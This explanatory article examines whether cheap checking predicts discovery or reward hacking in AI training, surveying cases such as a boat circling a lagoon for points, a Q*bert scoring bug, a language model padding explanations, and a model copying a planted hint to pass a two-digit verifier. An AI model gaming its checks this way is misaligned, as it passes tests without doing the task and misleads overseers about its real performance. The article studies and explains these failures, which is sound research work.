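# Does the gap between solving and checking predict whether AI systems discover solutions or game the test?

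## What is the generation-verification gap, and what is it said to predict?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Its designers often reward only the final result and don't specify how to reach it. AlphaGo, a Go program trained to win, played Move 37 in its match against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. In another case, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, placed these two results at opposite ends of one spectrum.

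Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. A well-known argument uses this gap to predict what rewarding AI systems for results will produce. It holds that they should find new solutions when the check is easy to run and sound, but should give answers that pass without solving the problem when the check is weaker than the system being checked.

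Generation means producing a candidate solution to a task, and verification means deciding whether a given candidate is correct. The verifier is the rule, software test suite, proof checker, person or other AI model whose verdict becomes the reward. The intended task is what the designers wanted done, which may differ from what the verifier tests. An outcome-only reward depends on the final result and not on how the system reached it. Under such a reward, a discovery is a solution that achieves the intended task by a method the designers did not supply. Gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is producing solutions that pass the check but fail the intended task, because training rewards them.

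For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the standard version of this set-up is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on the results of automated checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual procedure. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a 1 or a 0.

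### A puzzle, a sum and a diet

How much easier it is to check a solution than to find one varies widely from task to task. Jason Wei's July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples at three points in this range.

A sudoku is much harder to solve than to check. Solving one means filling a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9, which requires trying digits, following the consequences and backing out of contradictions. Checking a finished grid requires only reading 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the printed clues are still in place. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the total, because the obvious way to check is to repeat the roughly 900 column additions. Some claims are much harder to check than to propose. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but finding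 out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

Preparation can change these ratios. A competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once someone supplies the answer key, and a programming exercise becomes quick to check once someone has written tests with good coverage. *Rethinking Verifiability*, an undated blog post, adds that without the key, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the checker needs the derivation. The gap therefore depends on both the task and the information the verifier has. The same competition problem can have a wide gap in training, where the key exists, and a narrow one for a user who has no key.

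### Cost, accuracy and soundness

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain in *The Future of Facts* that researchers speak of "the" gap across very different settings. They sort the cases by whether facts, computations or aesthetic quality are being judged. For the argument about gaming, it is more useful to sort them by which of three things "easier" could mean.

On one reading, the gap means that checking a solution takes less work than producing one. The standard example comes from complexity theory, the study of how computing time grows with the size of a problem. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size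 is easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to solve. Davidson and colleagues overstate the case when they call generating "provably harder", because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, although nearly all theorists expect that they do.

The work a program does is also different from its length. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that adding a few lines that try candidate after candidate turns any verifier into a solver, so the shortest solver is never much longer than the shortest verifier. Measured by program length, the usual gap therefore disappears or reverses, even though this solver may need longer than the age of the universe to finish.

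The accuracy reading concerns what a given model can do: it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a formula for a generator *f* and a verifier *g*:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*'s scores) − *J*(*f*)

*J* is the average score of the answers when measured against the truth. In the simplest case, reweighting means discarding the answers that *g* scores poorly, so the gap is how much this filtering raises *J*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the gap is positive when an answer selected from several of the model's attempts is right more often than a single attempt. The selection method can be as simple as a majority vote.

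A model can be bad at checking answers even when checking takes little computation. Song and colleagues gave 4-by-4 sudokus to four Qwen-2 language models. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and keeping only the answers it judged correct raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The same filtering changed the three smaller models' accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On trivia questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Davidson and colleagues, however, did find a gap for facts. They trained eight models on invented facts, and the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, though more training usually closed the gap. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Davidson's team supplied the false candidates, whereas Song's models had to detect their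 own mistakes, which are presumably the ones they rate as most plausible.

Researchers still disagree about how general the accuracy gap is. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find verification easier than generation, but notes a contrary result.

Whether a verifier is sound is a separate question from how much work the check takes. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong solution, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. Accepting a solution that fails the intended task is a false positive, and rejecting a correct one is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi give a simple example of a false negative, in which a program that compares text character by character rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". For a false positive, suppose that an examiner checks only the last three digits of the 900-digit total. The check takes three column additions instead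 of 900, but it accepts any number that ends in the right three digits. Training against this examiner would not reward a system for getting the other digits right.

The Lego block case went wrong differently, because its designers made a specification error, a mismatch between the property a verifier tests and the intended task. Nothing suggests that the height measurement was faulty, since the bottom face really was high. A specification error is present even when the test is carried out perfectly. A check that takes little effort can therefore be unsound, like the examiner's glance at three digits, or it can be sound for the property it tests but test the wrong property.

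Not every false positive matters for training. Some are so rare or so haphazard that a system never learns to produce them, and the ones it can learn to produce reliably are exploitable errors. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, build this into their description of a good verifier, which should be sound, cheap and "robust under optimization". By the last they mean that a system trained to look for loopholes still cannot systematically collect reward for false claims. (They use the name "verification gap" for the shortage of such verifiers outside formal domains, which is yet another sense of the word.)

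### From ease of training to gaming

Wei's essay is the best-known statement of what cheap checking is good for. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
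2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict correlates with the quality of the solution as tightly as possible, which he calls low noise.
5. The reward is continuous, so that it ranks solutions by how good they are.

Wei's reason is mostly speed, because when the conditions hold, a neural network can take many training steps that each carry a lot of signal. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. One problem he mentions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Proposed packings are easy to check and rank, and Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

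The law is about how readily training raises a score. It doesn't address gaming, and a faulty score can rise as readily as a good one. The Lego task meets most of the law's conditions, because a simulator can measure the height of a face instantly, for many attempts in parallel, and on a continuous scale. If the task fails any condition, it is the fourth, and even that failure isn't obvious beforehand. In ordinary attempts, a raised bottom face probably does mean that the arm has lifted the block. This correlation breaks once the arm starts flipping the block, so measuring it before training would have given no warning.

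Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability* (2025). He argues that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while trained neural networks automate what people can verify. A task suits training if the system can practise it, which requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (some automatic process scores each one). Karpathy thinks this explains why language models have made "jagged" progress, improving quickly in mathematics and code and more slowly in creative or strategic work. Like Wei, he is explaining where performance rises. But neural networks also depend on specification in his account, because he says people train them by specifying objectives. The difficulty of writing down exactly what one wants has moved from the program to the reward, and the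 Lego arm exploited an error in how its reward was specified.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected around 60 examples. Their main claim is that gaming comes from a faulty task specification rather than a malfunction of the learning algorithm. A robot arm that flips a block instead of stacking it has failed for someone who wants blocks stacked, but it has succeeded for someone testing whether an algorithm can maximise a score, because it found a novel way to earn the reward. They use "task specification" broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. One simulated robot that had to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Another, which had to grasp an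 object while people judged it through a camera, hovered its hand between the camera and the object.

Specification therefore matters more as algorithms improve. If the reward is slightly wrong, a strong learner may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may end up closer to what the designers meant. Krakovna's team also concede that desirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish" them. This makes the argument harder to test, though less so where researchers can measure the true reward, meaning the score a perfect verifier of the intended task would give.

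Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that draws the optimistic conclusion, presenting RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Reddy and Karmakar also draw the pessimistic one, that human raters, learned reward models and AI judges all fail once a system optimises against them hard enough.

### The argument in steps

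Put together, the argument has five premises.

1. Training on an outcome-only reward makes a system more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts, by whatever route it finds.
2. Where checking is cheap, the system can make enough scored attempts to reach routes its designers did not supply.
3. A verifier that is sound and tests the intended task accepts only real solutions.
4. A verifier that is weaker than the system accepts some false positives that the system can learn to produce.
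5. Those false positives are easier to reach than real solutions with the same reward.

AI systems are likely to discover solutions when the check is easy to run, sound and aimed at the intended task, and to game the test when the check is weaker than the system.

Premises 1 to 3 support the prediction about discovery, and premises 1, 4 and 5 support the prediction about gaming. The low effort of checking appears only in premise 2, and the many attempts it allows will turn up rare loopholes as well as new solutions. So even when checking takes much less effort than solving, we can infer little about gaming until we know whether the check is sound.

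Premise 1 would be in doubt if systems kept doing the intended task after stumbling on a shortcut that earned more reward. It also applies only when the reward varies between attempts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One verifier checked only whether the model stated the decision correctly. Almost every attempt did, so in 137 of 150 training steps all attempts earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

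A task with a quick, sound check would be a counterexample to premise 2 if enormous numbers of attempts at it produced nothing new. Factoring very large numbers looks like such a task. Multiplication immediately confirms a correct answer, but every wrong guess scores zero, however close it came. Wei's fifth condition excludes such cases, so premise 2 needs a similar requirement, either that the check gives partial credit or that the system already succeeds now and then.

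Premise 3 is true by definition, which makes the whole argument hard to test. After any instance of gaming, a defender can say that the verifier must have been unsound or checking for the wrong thing, so no case of gaming can count against the argument. It makes a prediction only if someone grades the verifier before training starts, as Arunkumar and colleagues did. Their access-control programs were small enough for a computer to work out exactly which features of a request had determined each decision, so they knew the true reward for every explanation. They then degraded the verifier in several ways and measured, on prepared texts, how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low.

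One degraded version of the verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalise superfluous ones. In the advance test, it preferred the worse text about 21% of the time and tended to score generously. During training, the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Premises 4 and 5 predict this, because listing nearly every feature is easier than picking out the ones that matter.

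It would count against premise 4 if a capable system trained with a flawed verifier and its true reward still kept pace with its training reward. The same experiment may contain such a case. When the verifier was too coarse to tell certain related features apart, the training reward stayed within 0.02 of the true reward in both runs. The final true rewards were 0.84 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs with the exact verifier. With so few runs, it is safer to conclude that the system did not game the coarse verifier than that the verifier's flaw did not lower the true reward. Gupta and Joshi find the pattern more widely. Across the studies they reviewed, whether the system could exploit an error mattered more than how often the error occurred.

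Premise 4 therefore depends on what "weaker" means. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls a verifier weak if it is not equivalent to the truth. Under that definition, premise 4 predicts gaming almost everywhere, which the coarse verifier already contradicts. If "weaker" instead means that the system can reach the verifier's errors, premise 4 also becomes nearly true by definition, and the hard part is telling beforehand which errors the system can reach. Premise 5 is easier to test. It would be false if systems that had sampled both an exploit and an honest solution, at equal reward, regularly settled on the honest one.

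## Why would a sound check yield discovery and a weak one gaming?

The argument is easiest to derive for repeated sampling, which involves no training. A model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and someone uses the accepted attempts. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *f* the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct attempt.

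Of all attempts, a share *p* are correct and pass. Another 1 − *p* are wrong, and a fraction *f* of those pass too. The verifier therefore accepts *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all attempts, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

false share = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A sound verifier has an *f* of zero, so the false share is also zero, no matter how rare correct answers are. When *f* is 1%, the false share depends on how hard the task is, as these counts for a million attempts show.

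| Chance that an attempt is correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted at *f* = 1% | False share | *f* that would keep the false share at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 5,000 | about 1% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | about 50% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9,999 | about 99% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the supply of wrong answers changes. Medical screening has the same problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people is useful for a common disease, but when the disease is very rare, most of the positive results come from healthy people.

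This is why a wide gap between the effort of solving and the effort of checking does not protect against gaming. The gap is usually wide because correct attempts are rare, and the rarer they are, the more accurate the verifier must be. Sudoku avoids this problem only because its check has no false positives. But when the examiner reads only the last three digits of a 900-digit total, one in 1,000 wrong totals will pass, assuming they end in random digits. Wrong totals then make up about 0.1% of those that pass if the system adds correctly half the time, but about 91% if it is right once in 10,000 attempts.

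### What more attempts add

When answers take little effort to check, a system can make more attempts. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of being correct, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct answer, since 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 is about 0.95. If the check is sound, the user can accept any answer that passes, so the argument predicts discovery. Soundness guarantees only that an accepted answer is correct, though, and whether it is also new depends on which answers the system tries.

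If *f* is 1%, the verifier accepts about 300 false answers from the same 30,000 attempts, along with three correct ones. Someone who picks an accepted answer at random has about a 1% chance of getting a correct one. With ten times as many attempts, the verifier would accept about 3,000 false answers and 30 correct ones, which is the same ratio.

This flaw has little effect when there are only a few attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates the chance of getting a correct answer by picking at random from those accepted after *N* attempts. The formula multiplies the correct share of accepted answers by the chance that at least one answer has passed. If *p* and *f* are both 1%, the user gets a correct answer 4.8% of the time after five attempts, compared with 4.9% under a perfect verifier. After 500 attempts, the user gets one 50% of the time, compared with 99% under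 a perfect verifier.

These calculations assume that every problem is equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts therefore go mostly to problems where *p* is tiny, which are also the problems where false positives do the most damage. Adding more judges is not a dependable remedy either, because a third of the wrong answers to another set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

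### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect for computer programs. At the time, researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing new programs until one passed the tests. The team used the original tests from two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests in extended versions of the collections, which have far more tests. In one false positive, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

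Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, as the formula predicts when *p* falls. That share limits the accuracy of resampling, however many attempts the model makes. For some models, even this limit was lower than the stronger GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

The false share also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last, because the models solved the easy exercises within a few tries and later acceptances came mostly from hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct program at plus one and a false positive at minus four, and did not penalize computing time. Under that scoring, stopping after five attempts or fewer was best for all four models compared.

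The models in this study are now old, and most of the false positives were ordinary bugs that weak tests had missed. The study shows where false positives come from, but it didn't train any model to produce them, so it doesn't show that systems learn to seek them.

The formula also treats *f* as fixed for a given verifier, but it depends on which model's mistakes the verifier is judging. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the false share, but the mistakes it does make are harder to catch, which raises it. The first effect was larger for Stroebl's models, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it always will be.

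Many verifiers return a score, and the user decides how high it must be. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so each accepted answer takes more attempts. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, worked out how much accuracy this can buy. If *T* is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, then

accuracy = *Tp* / (*Tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

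For a given *p*, the share of generated answers that are correct, accuracy depends on the ratio of *T*, the verifier's chance of accepting a correct answer, to *f*, its chance of accepting a wrong one. If raising the threshold stops improving this ratio, accuracy stops improving too. For half the accepted answers to be correct, the ratio must be 99 when *p* is 1%, and 9,999 when *p* is 0.01%. If some threshold excludes every wrong answer and still admits a few correct ones, accuracy reaches 100%. More attempts can therefore make up for false negatives, but false positives limit accuracy. The same limit applies if the user instead generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

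Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from few attempts are almost no help in predicting this ceiling. Any early accuracy curve below 100% is consistent with some verifiers whose accuracy eventually rises to 100% and others whose accuracy falls to zero. In one test, a small Qwen3 model answered a school arithmetic question and several other models scored its answers. Choosing the top-scoring answer worked almost equally well with every verifier up to three attempts, but the verifiers' results diverged with more attempts. A verifier that looks adequate in a small trial may therefore fail in a long search such as training.

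### From accepting errors to learning them

Unlike sampling, training changes the model and therefore the answers it gives. Dorner and colleagues connect the two with a result about the best possible outcome of training. In a common set-up, the system is rewarded for passing the check and penalised for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches one that gives only accepted answers, in the same proportions as the original model did. The sampling formula then applies directly. With *p* at 0.01% and *f* at 1%, the fully trained system would pass every check and be wrong 99% of the time.

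That result describes an end point that training may not reach. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the path training takes. It assumes that the verifier and the mix of tasks stay fixed and that there are no false negatives. It also idealises training as a smooth flow along the exact gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises expected reward fastest. Under these assumptions, the average reward never falls, but correctness can.

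Let *A* be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let *q* be the false share. The chance of a correct answer is then *p* = *A*(1 − *q*). Suppose that a model passes 40% of the time and a quarter of its accepted answers are false, so it is right 30% of the time. Training raises acceptance to 50%. If the false share rises to 30%, the model is right 35% of the time and has improved. If it rises to 50%, the model is right only 25% of the time, although its reward has gone up. In general, reward rises while correctness falls when

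*A* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *A*)

The left side is the correctness lost because a growing share of accepted answers is false, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. A system therefore gets worse at the task only if the false share grows fast enough for the loss to exceed the gain. With a sound verifier, *q* stays at zero, so reward equals correctness and any increase in reward is an equal increase in correctness.

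Moya and colleagues then ask what makes the false share grow. They divide answers into correct ones (*G*), false positives (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For each group, *s* is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's probability. The false share grows exactly when

(*s_H* − *s_G*) · (*s_G* − *s_N*) + *q* |*s_H* − *s_G*|² > 0

The second term, called hack bias, reflects how false positives influence training in proportion to their share of the rewarded answers. It can never be negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows as false positives become more common.

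The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether learning what separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours false positives over correct answers. This could happen when training against the three-digit examiner. Learning to add the last few columns correctly would make a correct total more likely, but it might help false positives more, because they need only those columns to be right. Leakage can also be negative, when whatever makes answers correct also makes the shortcut less likely. The false share then shrinks, as long as it starts below a certain level. An unsound verifier can therefore still train a system towards correct solutions if the system already finds them often enough.

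The simplest case has one question and three possible answers: one correct, one false positive and one that the verifier rejects. If training adjusts a separate score for each answer, whichever of the two accepted answers starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. Resampling, by contrast, keeps their original proportions. A task where *p* is 0.01% and *f* is 1% starts with about a hundred false positives for every correct answer, so in this simple case training would make the imbalance worse. A real neural network shares parameters between answers and may not behave this way.

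In simulations where a policy chose one response at a time, Moya's team also found that the outcome depended on the starting point. When half of the accepted responses were false at the start, correctness declined throughout. With 30% false, it improved and then declined. With 10% false, both reward and correctness improved over the period they recorded.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model could pass by copying it. Before the reward training, they trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong answers the verifier would accept, and 40% were answers it would reject. After 20 rounds of training on the verifier's reward, the model passed the verifier on 99.4%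 of test prompts but answered only 2.2% correctly.

The researchers had put the shortcut in the prompt and taught the model to use it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often gaming arises unprompted. It does show that the effect also occurs outside the idealised mathematics, with sampled attempts and steps of ordinary size. It also supports premise 5, that false positives are easier to reach than real solutions, because correctness fell even though the verifier rewarded correct answers as much as copied hints.

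### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot guarantee that a developer will detect when a verifier accepts wrong answers, even if the record contains every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient. Their proof compares two possible worlds in which the verifier gives the same verdicts, but every answer it accepts is correct in the first world and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only those verdicts, so with the same random choices it leaves identical records in both worlds. Any alarm based on the record that goes off in the second world will therefore also go off in the first, where it is a false alarm.

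Knowing that some accepted answers are false isn't enough to identify which ones. If the labels "correct" and "false" are swapped across all the accepted answers, the verifier's verdicts fit both versions, so any method of picking out the false answers from the record must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. An adjustment that helps under one labelling does harm under the other, so no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce false positives without also reducing correct answers. A penalty for drifting from the original model has the same limitation, because it restricts how far the model moves but not in which direction.

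These proofs rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth turns out to be. Detection may still be possible in practice, because people usually know something about the task. Anyone who knows the digit-replacement rules can read a few answers and see that they are wrong. But that knowledge comes from outside the verifier and isn't contained in a rising reward curve.

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. A correction that changes the parameters to make the false positives found in audits less likely may also make correct answers less likely, because the two share parameters. This happened at first in one simulation. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either correct or false, so if their total probability is unaffected,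 any probability the correction takes from false positives goes to correct answers.

In theory, this makes false positives rarer and correct answers more common if the audits cover every false positive the model still produces and the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. Partial auditing can also work if the false positives it finds and the ones it misses have similar enough effects on the parameters. In the digit experiment, correctness reached 2.2% without audits, 95.2% when the team audited a quarter of the accepted answers, and 97.2% when they audited all of them.

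An audit is in effect a second, sounder verifier applied to fewer answers, so the method requires finding one. This is easy for digit replacement, where a computer can produce the right answer instantly. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would be much harder where experts have to judge each one, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate audits weaken the correction.

The analysis also assumes that the verifier never rejects correct answers. If it sometimes does, reducing false positives no longer guarantees that correctness rises, because the system may also be losing correct answers that the verifier rejects. The analysis doesn't cover verifiers that developers revise during training, or the finite steps and other adjustments used in practical training, although the digit experiment included some of those adjustments. It also describes groups of answers by their average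 effect on the parameters and doesn't establish which particular errors a system can learn to produce. Experiments with deliberately injected verifier errors address that question.

### When nothing passes

A sound check can also lead to neither discovery nor gaming if the system almost never produces an answer that passes, because it then has almost nothing to learn from. This doesn't show up in Moya's analysis, which uses the exact gradient and so includes even a solution with a one-in-10,000 chance of being produced. Real training uses only the attempts that are sampled.

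In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method and the one in the digit experiment, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average, encouraging attempts that score above it and discouraging those below. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that the model can learn from a group with both passes and failures, but if all the attempts fail or all pass, each reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Rewards became uninformative in the access-control experiment because the attempts all passed.

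*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training language models, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. More computing does not necessarily help. *POPE* (2026) explains that training on such problems stalls even with larger batches or longer runs. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that while every attempt fails, the rewards are the same for problems the model is close to solving and those it is nowhere near solving.

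Developers can sometimes get past this barrier by making success more common at first. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a model a graph-search task on which it never succeeded. Methods that gave denser rewards, encouraged varied attempts or assigned credit more precisely all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the original task, without any change to the training algorithm. Developers can also supply part of a solution during training. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), giving a model the opening of a worked solution raised its average reward on hard MATH problems from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the longest opening. Both methods raise *p* without changing the verifier.

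They also bear on gaming, because a slightly unsound check still gives rewards on a task the model almost never solves. Suppose again that *p* is 0.01% and that the model makes eight attempts at each problem. With a sound check, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, about one group in 13 contains a false positive. The model then receives a learning signal roughly a hundred times as often, but nearly all of it rewards wrong answers.

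## Does the prediction hold in games?

Board games are the strongest case for the argument. A computer can apply the rules of chess or Go to a finished game almost instantly and determine exactly who won, so a system can play millions of games and get a correct result for each. Self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself, also avoids the problem of having only failures to learn from. Because the two sides are equally strong, there are wins as well as losses even when both play terribly.

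DeepMind's AlphaZero had almost nothing else to learn from. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They gave it no knowledge of a game beyond the rules and trained a separate copy for each. For any position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the game's result. Before each move, a search guided by both explores possible continuations, and the share of the search that goes to each move, π, serves as an improved version of *p*. When the game ends, the rules give a result *z* of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

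(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*

along with a penalty on large parameters. The first term brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to the search's. Apart from the rules, only *z* comes from outside the system.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, by 60 games to 40.

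These matches were a useful second check, because a system that trains only against itself might learn only how to beat itself. Stockfish worked quite differently, examining about 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero also found on its own each of the 12 openings that people play most often, which suggests that it had learned real chess from its rewards. But the skill was narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

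AlphaGo's Move 37, the argument's standard example of discovery, is slightly less clear-cut than these results. AlphaGo won that game against Lee Sedol, but the rules of Go determine who wins, not how good a single move is. The view that this move was pivotal comes from people who studied the game.

### Accurate scores for unwanted play

Many video games also keep an exact score, and training on it has produced some of the best-known examples of AI systems gaming the test. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The trained system instead steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The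 boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it averaged 20% more points than human players.

The fault was in the choice of score, which OpenAI called a misspecified reward. The game counted the targets correctly, and its simulation of the water and boats worked properly. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind trace the problem to reward shaping, which is rewarding a system for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless it is "potential-based". In a race, a potential-based reward would give points for getting closer to the finish and take back as many for moving away, so a boat that circled would gain nothing. Rewarding only a first-place finish would also have made circling in the lagoon worthless, but a boat steering at random would almost never have earned that reward.

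In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player jumps between platforms to complete each level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play it in *Back to Basics*. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each copy play the game, and combined the 50 that scored highest. It used only the total score, so the reward depended only on the outcome, as it does when a chess program is rewarded only for the result of a game.

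One of the resulting players stopped trying to complete the level. It jumped off the platform when an enemy was beside it, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. Another player completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers didn't know why. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, the previous record was about 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug.

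In both cases the algorithm received the score that the game displayed. In the first, the game apparently worked as designed, so any fault lay in choosing total points as the goal. In the second, the fault lay in the simulator, because the game's program awarded points that its designers never intended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called both "novel solutions" rather than failures, which makes sense because they were comparing algorithms by how many points they could score.

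The same network triggered the bug in only eight of 30 test games and scored poorly in the other 22. Those eight games, at nearly a million points each, raised its average to about 263,000, while the networks from the two other training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. If each game were scored only as a pass or a fail, a trick that works in eight of 30 games would score lower than honest play that succeeds in half of them. Wei's fifth condition, a continuous reward, makes training easier, but it can also give a false positive a far higher reward than any real solution.

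Hide-and-seek gave a more ambiguous result. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play the game in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Players also lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area, so the designers had already ruled out one unwanted way to hide.

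After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto a box and riding it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes.

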